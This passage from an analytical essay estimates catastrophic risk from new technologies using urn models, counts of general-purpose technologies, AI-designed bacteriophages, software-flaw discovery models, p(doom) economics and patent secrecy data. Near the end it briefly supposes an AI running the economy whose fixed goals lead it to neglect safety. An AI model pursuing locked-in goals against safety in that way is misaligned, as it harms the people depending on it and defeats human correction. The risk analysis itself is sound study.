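Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it leads to many further inventions. In their book *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar identified 24 such technologies since the beginning of agriculture. Reamer (2014), in *The Impacts of Technological Invention on Economic Growth*, gives examples from their six classes, including bronze, writing, the waterwheel, the steam engine, mass production and biotechnology.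 The 24 technologies appeared at a rate of two or three per millennium, though much faster in recent times.

If each of these opened one very large design space, the history of technology contains 24 draws. The world now publishes 24 science and engineering papers every four minutes.

Other scholars would list different technologies. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, acknowledge that some scholars recognize only two or three general purpose technologies since the industrial revolution (steam, electricity and perhaps information technology). Timothy Bresnahan, who helped introduce the concept, would lengthen the list by including technologies that transform a single industry. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why its list includes the wheel but not the screw, the pulley,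 the lever or the ball bearing. He also doubts that factory production is definite enough to count as a technique.

Bekar and colleagues reply that every classification has borderline cases. They offer six tests for a general-purpose technology, one of which is that it has no close substitutes. That test rules out the felt-tip pen, which the economic historian Alexander Field had suggested as a general-purpose invention of little importance. Lasers pass all six tests, although they caused no upheaval in the economy. However, the tests do not establish when a technology becomes general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues say the electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but that people can argue about exactly when.

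They also separate these technologies from the principles behind them, and they count the genetic code as a principle. Biotechnology became a technology only after biologists had found enzymes that cut DNA at chosen points, a way to sort the fragments and a way to join them. Some economists count only the joining technique. One could therefore date the opening of this design space to any of at least four discoveries, much as with fission.

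Fission is not among the 24 technologies. It has obvious substitutes as a source of electricity, such as coal and hydropower, so it would fail the test that excludes the felt-tip pen. This is a serious problem for anyone using the list to estimate the chance of a black ball. The economists chose technologies with a broad range of uses, and fission was too narrow to qualify even though it produced Bostrom's clearest gray ball.

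### Four percent for the next draw

With 24 past draws, all harmless, the rule of succession gives a chance of 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent, that the next one is black. This figure depends heavily on who wrote the list and what they counted as a draw. With only three past draws, the chance would be 20 percent. A list that included screws and pulleys might easily reach 200 draws, which would lower the chance to 0.5 percent.

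A longer list also means more draws to come. If the 24 design spaces had arrived evenly over 10,000 years, we would expect about a quarter of a draw in the next century, with about a 1 percent chance of a black ball. If the recent pace brought eight new spaces in the next century, the chance would be 24 percent.

The uniform prior is especially hard to defend here because it implies that the first technology on the list, at the beginning of agriculture, had an even chance of being a black ball.

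Design spaces also raise a problem that the other units mostly avoid. A space may take centuries to search, whereas people can usually tell within a few years whether an invention has destroyed civilization. Nobody has finished searching biotechnology or computing, so it is too early to count them as harmless draws. If six of the 24 spaces are still being searched, the record contains only 18 completed draws, and the rule gives 5 percent for the next. More importantly, the danger might come from a space that people opened fifty years ago rather than from the next one.

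### Genomes written by a language model

AI can add to risk by opening new design spaces or by searching those already open. If each draw is a new design space, searching an existing one doesn't add to the number of draws. AlphaFold's database, for example, contains hundreds of millions of predicted protein structures, but they came from one new method.

A harder case is the first use of AI to design whole genomes. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, preprint 2025, published in *Science* in August 2026) describes new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers gave theirs a known phage, ΦX174, as a template. According to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), the model produced thousands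 of possible genomes, and the researchers synthesized nearly 300 of them. Sixteen worked, and a few did better than the natural phage in laboratory tests. A mixture of the 16 also overcame resistance in bacteria immune to ΦX174, which is one reason to hope for new treatments.

Counting candidates gives thousands of draws, and counting working phages gives 16. Counting design spaces gives one at most.

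The case for counting zero new design spaces is that the space was already open. Chemists assembled the genome of ΦX174 from synthetic DNA in 2003, so a laboratory with the right equipment could have tried other sequences at any time since. King and colleagues also stayed fairly close to nature, using a natural template and design criteria taken from related phages. Brian Hie, who created the model, still lists greater novelty and better control among the biggest open questions.

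The case for one rests on the word "searchable", because a space is not open in any useful sense if nobody can find anything in it. The genome is about 5,400 letters long, with four possible letters at each position, so the number of possible sequences has more than 3,200 digits. Practically none of them would work. A team that synthesized 300 at random would find nothing, whereas the model's success rate, after the researchers' filtering, was about 1 in 18.

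But random sequences are an unfairly weak comparison, because biologists could already make small changes to a natural phage and expect many of the results to survive. The model moved further from natural phages than that. One of the 16 has a DNA-packaging protein from a distant branch of evolution. The difference between a new space and a longer reach into an old one is a matter of degree, which is the same problem that made capabilities hard to count when cost changed in steps. Counting one new space seems better if the method carries over to other genomes, and Hie is already working on longer ones.

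The field seems young, judging by its literature. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes scientific publications, found 88 documents on designing DNA with such models, and only eight concern whole genomes or chromosomes. Nearly half of the 88 are about gene editing, a design space that biologists opened without AI.

Hie argues that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that developers can build safety checks into the models. He has made the model freely available, though he grants that somebody could misuse a modified version. His comparison may well be right about today's designs. But the color of a design space depends on what people will find in it after years of searching with better tools, and 16 harmless phages are very little evidence about that.

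This case also suggests why AI may be better at searching existing design spaces than at opening new ones. A model of this kind learns from examples, so it works best where nature or earlier researchers have provided many. For example, nobody could have trained a model on reactors before fission was discovered.

### AI as a single draw

AI may be one of the balls in the urn. Mercatus Center's *General-Purpose Technologies Are Key To Unleashing Economic Growth* lists it with fusion energy and biotechnology as a potential general-purpose technology. Like hybrid corn, AI is a method that people adapt to one problem after another, and Griliches's phrase describes AI at least as well as it describes hybrid corn. If the method is the draw, the phages, the protein structures and the 372 solved problems in OpenAI's manuscripts are all results of a draw that has already happened.

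One could even argue that AI is not a new draw. Bekar and colleagues treat a general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge, so the dynamo, the alternator and the transformer all belong to electricity. By the same reasoning, AI could be the latest stage of computing, which is already on the list.

The argument that AI multiplies draws looks much weaker under either count. Suppose the next century would bring eight new design spaces without AI, and AI is a ninth. The AI multiplier is then 9/8, or about 1.1, and the chance of a black ball under the rule of succession rises from 24 to 26 percent.

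But this leaves out triggering. Bekar and colleagues point out that general-purpose technologies enable one another, as computers and electricity did for biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. *Interacting Innovation Processes* (Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti, 2023) extends the urn with triggering to several urns, which could stand for different fields, and a novelty in one can add new colors to all the others. AI would be a single draw from the computing urn that also adds balls to the urns for biology, chemistry and mathematics. If it doubled the number of other design spaces from eight to 16, the century would contain 17 draws, and the chance of a black ball would be 40 percent.

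Weitzman's model gives a separate reason to expect something like this. If the labor of sorting through possible ideas is the main limit on new ones, a technology that does the sorting is more important than one that only adds another idea to combine. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of developing AI, so drawing AI may speed up later draws in a way that none of the other 24 did.

It will take a long time to tell from a count of new design spaces whether AI has made them appear more often. At eight per century, a decade brings 0.8 on average. If they arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in ten years is 45 percent, and it is still 20 percent if AI doubles the rate.

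## Whether any unit keeps the hazard per draw stable

The hazard per draw can be stable in two senses. It is stable over time if a draw made in 1850 was as likely to be black as one made today. The rule of succession depends on this, because it uses old draws to estimate the risk of new ones. The hazard is stable under AI if AI changes the number of draws per year without changing the chance that each one is black. The claim that AI multiplies the yearly hazard assumes this kind of stability.

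The hazard per draw can be stable over time without being stable under AI, and vice versa. Suppose that for a century one in every hundred papers in a field reported a dangerous experiment. The hazard per paper was stable over that century, but it would halve if language models doubled the number of papers about the same experiments. Or suppose that the hazard per draw doubles with every 100,000 draws because researchers keep moving into more dangerous territory, and that AI only helps them make the same discoveries sooner. Draw number 500,000 then has the same hazard with or without AI, even though the hazard rises over time.

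With that kind of drift, the yearly hazard rises by far more than the AI multiplier. If the field makes 10,000 draws a year without AI and 100,000 with it, the hazard per draw after five years is 1.4 times its starting value without AI and 32 times with it. The field with AI is then making ten times as many draws, each about 23 times as dangerous, so its yearly hazard is about 226 times what it would be without AI.

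### Counting in accumulated hazard

One unit keeps the hazard stable in both senses, but only by definition. If λ(*s*) is the hazard rate at time *s*, the accumulated hazard up to time *t* is

Λ(*t*) = ∫₀^*t* λ(*s*) d*s*

and we can call any fixed amount of it, such as 0.001, one draw. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year for fifty years, and AI then raises it to 0.5 percent a year for ten years. The first fifty years contain 50 draws and the next ten contain another 50. Every draw has the same chance of about 1 in 1,000 of being black, and the AI multiplier is 5, exactly the factor by which the yearly hazard rose.

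The general result is the random time change theorem. If time is measured in accumulated hazard instead of hours, events form a Poisson process with an average of one per unit of hazard. The version in *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) covers any series of separate events whose rate is bounded and always positive, even if the rate depends on everything that has happened so far. The hazard must build up continuously, so the theorem does not cover a single nuclear test with a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, which would add all its hazard in an instant.

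Nobody can count draws in this unit without already knowing the hazard. *A test for dependence between two point processes on the real line* (2014) applies the theorem on the condition that the accumulated rate is known. Statisticians mostly use the theorem to check a guess about the rate, as *Hawkes Processes* (2015) explains. They convert the times of events into accumulated hazard and see whether the result looks like a Poisson process with one event per unit. This works for trades on an electricity market, but not for black balls, because none has been drawn and so there are no times to convert.

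The record allows only one rough check. The upper limit of about 1.2 percent a year since 1750 corresponds to a total hazard of 3, but we can't tell from the record whether that hazard built up evenly by the year, by the paper or by the invention.

People could count a useful unit without knowing the hazard, and the count would still rise in step with the hazard. Miles driven come fairly close for road accidents, but researchers know this only because they have many crashes to compare with the mileage.

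### Whether the order of draws matters

Without any such events, we can still ask whether there is a reason to treat one draw differently from another. Someone who sees no reason to can judge the draws exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. The rule of succession assumes exchangeability, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made it central to his theory of probability. He proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence of black and white draws to be exchangeable must assign probabilities as if the urn had a fixed but unknown share of black balls, θ, and each draw independently had a chance θ of being black. Judging draws exchangeable therefore amounts to believing that the hazard per draw is stable.

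Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes what somebody knows, not how the urn physically works. Draws might be exchangeable for someone who knows nothing about the balls, but not for a researcher who can feel the textures Bostrom gives them.

If draws are exchangeable, then on present knowledge the next draw and the ten-thousandth after it have the same chance of being black. Both estimates fall by the same amount as harmless draws accumulate. Anyone who expects later draws to be riskier or safer than the next one has therefore rejected exchangeability.

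A black ball that destroys civilization complicates the test because it ends the sequence. No white ball could follow it, so strictly speaking the order always matters. We can avoid this problem by asking what color each later ball would have been if civilization had survived to draw it.

Papers are a poor unit for keeping the hazard per draw stable. Nobody could have published a method for synthesizing a virus in 1850, so a paper's date is evidence about its risk. Over a few years before 2022, when the number of papers published worldwide grew by about 5 percent a year, treating papers as exchangeable may have been a tolerable approximation. It is much less reasonable now that AI increases the number of papers without a matching increase in the range of topics.

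Inventions are a somewhat better unit than papers, since counting them leaves out split papers and papers with nothing new. But most people would think gene editing more likely to be a black ball than the zip fastener, and gene editing had to come after the discovery of DNA. Whether the hazard per invention is stable under AI depends on whether AI brings the same inventions sooner or different ones. OpenAI's 372 solved problems in mathematics and computer science suggest that the mix has changed.

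If each new capability counts as one draw, the hazard per draw plainly changes over time, because a fall in a weapon's price is much more dangerous once the weapon is already cheap. Yet capabilities come closest to keeping the hazard stable when AI contributes to discovery. If we know what people can do, who can do it and at what cost, it makes little difference to the danger whether an AI or a human made it possible. But each fall in price still has its own hazard, so we can't multiply a single number by the count of capabilities.

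If each new design space counts as one draw, much of the danger arises between draws, as people try more designs in spaces that are already open. Suppose a space contains 1,000 designs, one of them lethal, and people normally try ten before they lose interest. They have a 1 percent chance of finding the lethal one. If AI lets them try 500, the chance rises to 50 percent, even though no new space has opened.

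### When AI multiplies some draws more than others

Suppose a field makes 1,000 draws a year. Ten are risky, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being black, and the other 990 are completely safe. The hazard per year is 0.1 percent, and the average hazard per draw is 1 in a million. Now suppose AI multiplies the safe draws by 10 and the risky ones by 2. The field makes 9,920 draws a year, 9.9 times as many, but the yearly hazard only doubles. The average hazard per draw falls to about 1 in 5 million, although no individual draw is safer than before.

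Multiplying the old hazard by the increase in draws gives too low an estimate when risky draws grow faster than safe ones. If AI doubles the safe draws and multiplies the risky ones by 10, the total rises only 2.1-fold while the hazard rises tenfold, so the estimate would miss nearly four-fifths of the new risk.

The size of the error also depends on how safe the ordinary draws are. The table uses the first mixture again, in which AI multiplies ordinary draws by 10 and risky ones by 2.

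| Hazard of an ordinary draw, compared with a risky one | Rise in the yearly hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0-fold |
| One thousandth | 2.7-fold |
| One hundredth | 6.0-fold |
| One tenth | 9.3-fold |
| The same | 9.9-fold |

If an ordinary draw carries one hundredth the risk of a risky one, the 990 ordinary draws together carry about as much risk as the ten risky ones, so multiplying the ordinary draws raises the total hazard substantially. Someone who knew both multipliers exactly, but not how concentrated the danger was, could only say that the hazard had risen between twofold and tenfold.

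The average hazard per draw stays the same only if AI's multiplier for a kind of draw is uncorrelated with how dangerous that kind is, and there is little reason to expect that. AI has so far helped more with proofs and text than with experiments, which have to wait for laboratories. So the average hazard per draw has probably fallen if the worst dangers come from biology, but it may well have risen if they come from software.

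The obvious remedy is to count different kinds of draws separately. Statisticians call draws partially exchangeable if their order doesn't matter within a group but the groups may differ, and Fortini and Petrone review several forms of this. Each group then has its own hazard, but also a shorter record. Suppose people have made 100,000 harmless inventions without AI and 500 with it. If all of these form one sequence, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 100,502 chance that the next invention is black. If AI-assisted inventions are a separate group with its own uniform prior, the chance that the next one is black is 1 in 502, about 200 times as high. The longer record of inventions made without AI is relevant to AI-assisted ones only if there is some reason to think the two groups are alike.

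### Easy discoveries come first

Even without AI, the hazard can rise because people find the easy things first. If an urn holds 90 white balls and 10 black ones, and each white ball is ten times as easy to draw as each black one, the chance that the first ball is black is 10/(10 × 90 + 10), or 1.1 percent. Once 80 white balls are gone, it is 10/(10 × 10 + 10), or 9.1 percent. Some of that rise occurs because the urn is small and is running out of white balls. If all the balls were equally easy to draw, removing 80 white ones would still raise the hazard fivefold, from 10 percent to 50 percent.

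A long run of white balls can be badly misleading if black balls are harder to reach. The chance of drawing 80 white balls in a row is then about 12 percent, compared with only 1 in 94 million if all balls are equally easy to reach. Someone who drew 80 white balls and assumed that all balls were equally easy to reach would reasonably conclude that the urn held hardly any black ones, even though half of the remaining 20 were black.

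Dienes and Lennek (2006), in *Fighting the Floating Correlations*, describe the same problem in string theory. The theory permits perhaps 10^500 models of physics, so physicists generate some at random and count how many have a property they care about. But some models turn up far more often than others, because many different starting choices lead to them. These soon appear only as repeats, so each new model found is increasingly likely to be one that is rarely drawn, and the measured share of such models rises, or "floats", as the sample grows. Dienes and Lennek simulated an urn of 310,000 models, a third of which were "good". When good models were harder or easier to find than the rest, their share among the models found kept changing, and it reached one third only once the search had covered the whole urn.

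Their correction is to compare two kinds of model at points where the search has covered each equally well, as measured by how often a draw of that kind is a repeat. This cannot work for black balls, because it would require drawing the same one more than once.

If AI speeds up the draws without changing their order, the hazard at any given stage is unchanged, but people reach the dangerous stage sooner. In the small urn, if no black ball has appeared before the eighth year, the hazard in that year is 1.2 percent at one draw a year and 48 percent at ten draws a year.

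AI may also change the order of draws. Dienes and Lennek point out that how easy a model is to find depends on the technique used to generate models. A new technique can therefore change the hazard at once. If AI made the black balls in the small urn as easy to draw as the white ones, the chance of drawing a black ball first would rise from 1.1 percent to 10 percent.

Software flaws show the difference between searching faster and searching better. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the number of new flaws that people find in a program each week as *C* × *t*^(−α), where *t* is the number of weeks since the search began. A large α means that discoveries soon dry up. For outsiders whom companies pay to report flaws, α is about 0.4 and *C* is about 6. For a simple program that feeds random changes into software to make it crash, α is between 2 and 4. Lohn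 and Jackson then imagine one AI system that searches ten times as fast as the human group, and another that starts at the human rate but has an α ten times smaller. Their formula gives roughly these totals:

| Searcher | Flaws found in one year | Flaws found in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human group | 97 | 416 |
| AI that is ten times as fast | 386 | 1,657 |
| AI with a smaller α | 271 | 2,524 |

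The faster system finds about four times as many flaws as people do, not ten times, because it uses up the easy ones. The system with the smaller α starts more slowly but keeps finding flaws that people would rarely reach. If the hardest flaws to find were also the most dangerous, the slower-starting system could add more risk than the faster one even in the first year, when it finds fewer flaws, and counting flaws would then rank the two systems' risk in the wrong order.

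### Discoveries that change the color of others

A ball's color can also depend on which balls are already out of the urn. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In the "easy nukes" story, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the simple method and closes if people develop affordable protection or lose the ability to make the bombs. Such draws are not exchangeable, since drawing a vaccine and then the pathogen is safer than drawing the pathogen first.

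Suppose that a technology and its antidotes arrive in random order, and that the technology is black only if it arrives first. With *k* antidotes, its chance of being black is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 50 percent for one antidote and 10 percent for nine. A discovery that adds another antidote makes a technology still in the urn less likely to be black.

Other discoveries make balls already drawn more dangerous. The published genome of a deadly virus might do little harm for decades, until cheap DNA synthesis lets many people build the virus. Assigning all the hazard to either the genome or the synthesis machine would be arbitrary, because neither is dangerous without the other.

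AI can affect how long a vulnerability stays open. Suppose that once a weapon exists, there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody uses it, and that an antidote takes ten years to discover and five to distribute. The chance of an attack before the antidote reaches everyone is 79 percent. If AI cuts discovery to one year but distribution still takes five, the chance falls to 47 percent. If it also cuts distribution to six months, the chance is 15 percent. But if AI also helps attackers, so that the yearly chance of an attack is 50 percent, the chance of an attack during a six-year wait is 98 percent. The same invention can therefore have very different hazards depending on what else AI speeds up.

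Lohn and Jackson report that for about half of all known software flaws, half of the affected systems have installed the patch within roughly 100 days. In their model, 81 percent of systems are still unpatched after 30 days, so an attacker who needs a month to exploit a flaw finds most systems vulnerable. An attacker who needs a day finds 99 percent of them vulnerable. If systems installed patches ten times as fast, the shares would be 12 percent and 93 percent. The flaw is the same in all four cases. Lohn and Jackson concluded that faster installation could matter more than AI that writes either attacks or patches. Their estimates come from 2022, so the delays may have changed.

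A technology's color also depends on how many people can use it, which AI may increase by supplying the skill people lack. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 percent. The effect is small because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely to kill a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for devastation could therefore lie anywhere across several powers of ten. If that range is four powers of ten, a tenfold increase in the number of people capable of an attack would turn up to an additional quarter of such weapons black.

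### Hazard without draws

Some economic models of catastrophe contain no draws at all. In these models the hazard depends on how much technology or consumption a society has, and not on how fast it makes discoveries. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, an analysis of how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth, discuss a formula from earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell:

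hazard per year = *m* × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β)

*C* is consumption and *H* is "safety goods", the things a society produces to reduce the risk. The constant *m* sets the overall scale, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it.

If all research stops, the hazard from new draws in the urn model falls to zero, but the hazard in this formula stays the same as long as consumption does. The two models also differ in timing. Suppose AI immediately multiplies discoveries by ten, and consumption grows by 26 percent a year, reaching ten times its initial level after a decade. With a fixed hazard per draw, the yearly hazard rises tenfold at once. With ε at 1 and no change in safety goods, it rises 26 percent in the first year and takes the whole decade to rise tenfold.

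Growiec and Prettner prefer two more conservative formulas for their own calculations. In one, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, and in the other it approaches a fixed ceiling. They measure consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. If it rises from 10 times that minimum to 100 times, the three formulas give quite different results:

| How the hazard depends on consumption | Rise in the yearly hazard |
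|---|---|
| In proportion (ε = 1, safety goods unchanged) | 10-fold |
| With its logarithm | 2-fold |
| Towards a ceiling, as 1 − e^(−0.1(*C* − 1)) | 1.7-fold |

Safety goods could cancel the increase. With ε at 1, offsetting the effect of a tenfold rise in consumption on the hazard takes ten times the safety goods if β is 1, a hundred times if β is one half, and about three times if β is 2. Growiec and Prettner worry that if an AI in charge of the economy had its goals fixed before anybody recognized the danger, it might never make the growing sacrifices for safety that Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect of richer societies.

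The level of consumption seems a natural measure for dangers such as greenhouse gases and toxic pollution, both on Growiec and Prettner's list, which build up through production even if nobody invents anything. Consumption also fits Bostrom's worse version of global warming better than a count of discoveries does. For a physics experiment with an unexpected result, the number of new experiments is a better guide. Growiec and Prettner also list nuclear war and the release of a bioweapon, which involve both discovery and ongoing activity, since somebody has to invent the weapon and the danger then lasts for as long as people keep it.

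We could assign that lasting danger to the original draw, but only if we forecast how long it will last. A weapon that adds a 0.1 percent risk each year carries a total risk of 1 percent if the world gets rid of it after ten years and 9.5 percent if that takes a hundred, so counting the invention as one draw doesn't determine its hazard.

One of Harling's four ways of counting, which treats every $1 billion of world output as a draw with a fixed hazard, already belongs with these models. It makes the yearly hazard proportional to the size of the economy, whether or not anybody discovers anything. Output and discoveries have mostly grown together, so the historical record is little help in choosing which of the two to count. AI could make discoveries grow faster than output, because a model can solve hundreds of mathematical problems long before the solutions affect consumption.

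### Secrecy orders on patents

US patent secrecy orders offer a rough way to check whether the average danger per invention changes over time. Each order is based on the opinion of the head of an interested government agency (Federal Register, 2025). If the average danger and the officials' standard didn't change, the share of patent applications placed under new orders should stay about the same.

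The number of new orders has changed a great deal. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office data, and the earlier figures from the federation's reports on fiscal 2011, 2016 and 2017.

| Fiscal year | New secrecy orders | Orders in effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 143 | 5,241 |
| 2016 | 121 | 5,680 |
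| 2017 | 132 | 5,784 |
| 2020 | 45 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 6,471 |

USPTO (2026) testified that the patent office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before. That puts the 2024 total at about 466,000, so officials issued roughly one new order for every 1,300 applications that year. New orders rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2024. The rate of orders per application could have stayed the same only if the office had received fewer than 60,000 applications in 2020, which is not plausible.

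Inventions probably did not become eight times as dangerous in four years. The Federation of American Scientists notes that most orders apply to inventions developed with government involvement, so the number of orders depends heavily on military research and on how officials review it. The Navy and the Air Force accounted for 183 of the 231 additional orders in 2024. Orders of the type used for classified inventions rose from 8 to 94 that year, which looks more like a change in how the armed forces handle their own secrets than a change in how dangerous inventions are. The Energy Department, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, sponsored one new order in 2024, down from seven the year before.

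The number also varied widely before AI could have affected it much. It rose by 66 percent in 2011, and by 2020 it had fallen to less than a third of the 2011 figure. The table ends in September 2024, before AI agents did much inventing, so it gives some evidence about stability over time but almost none about stability under AI. Even the evidence over time is limited, because the table measures what officials wanted to keep secret, which might include a better submarine detector that is nowhere near a black ball.

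Secrecy orders on private inventions would be a better guide. In fiscal 2017, 39 of the 132 new orders were "John Doe" orders, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as applying to private inventors whose work the government does not own. A rise in these orders per private application would be harder to attribute to military spending. This measure would still miss dangerous inventions that officials failed to recognize or whose inventors never applied for a patent.
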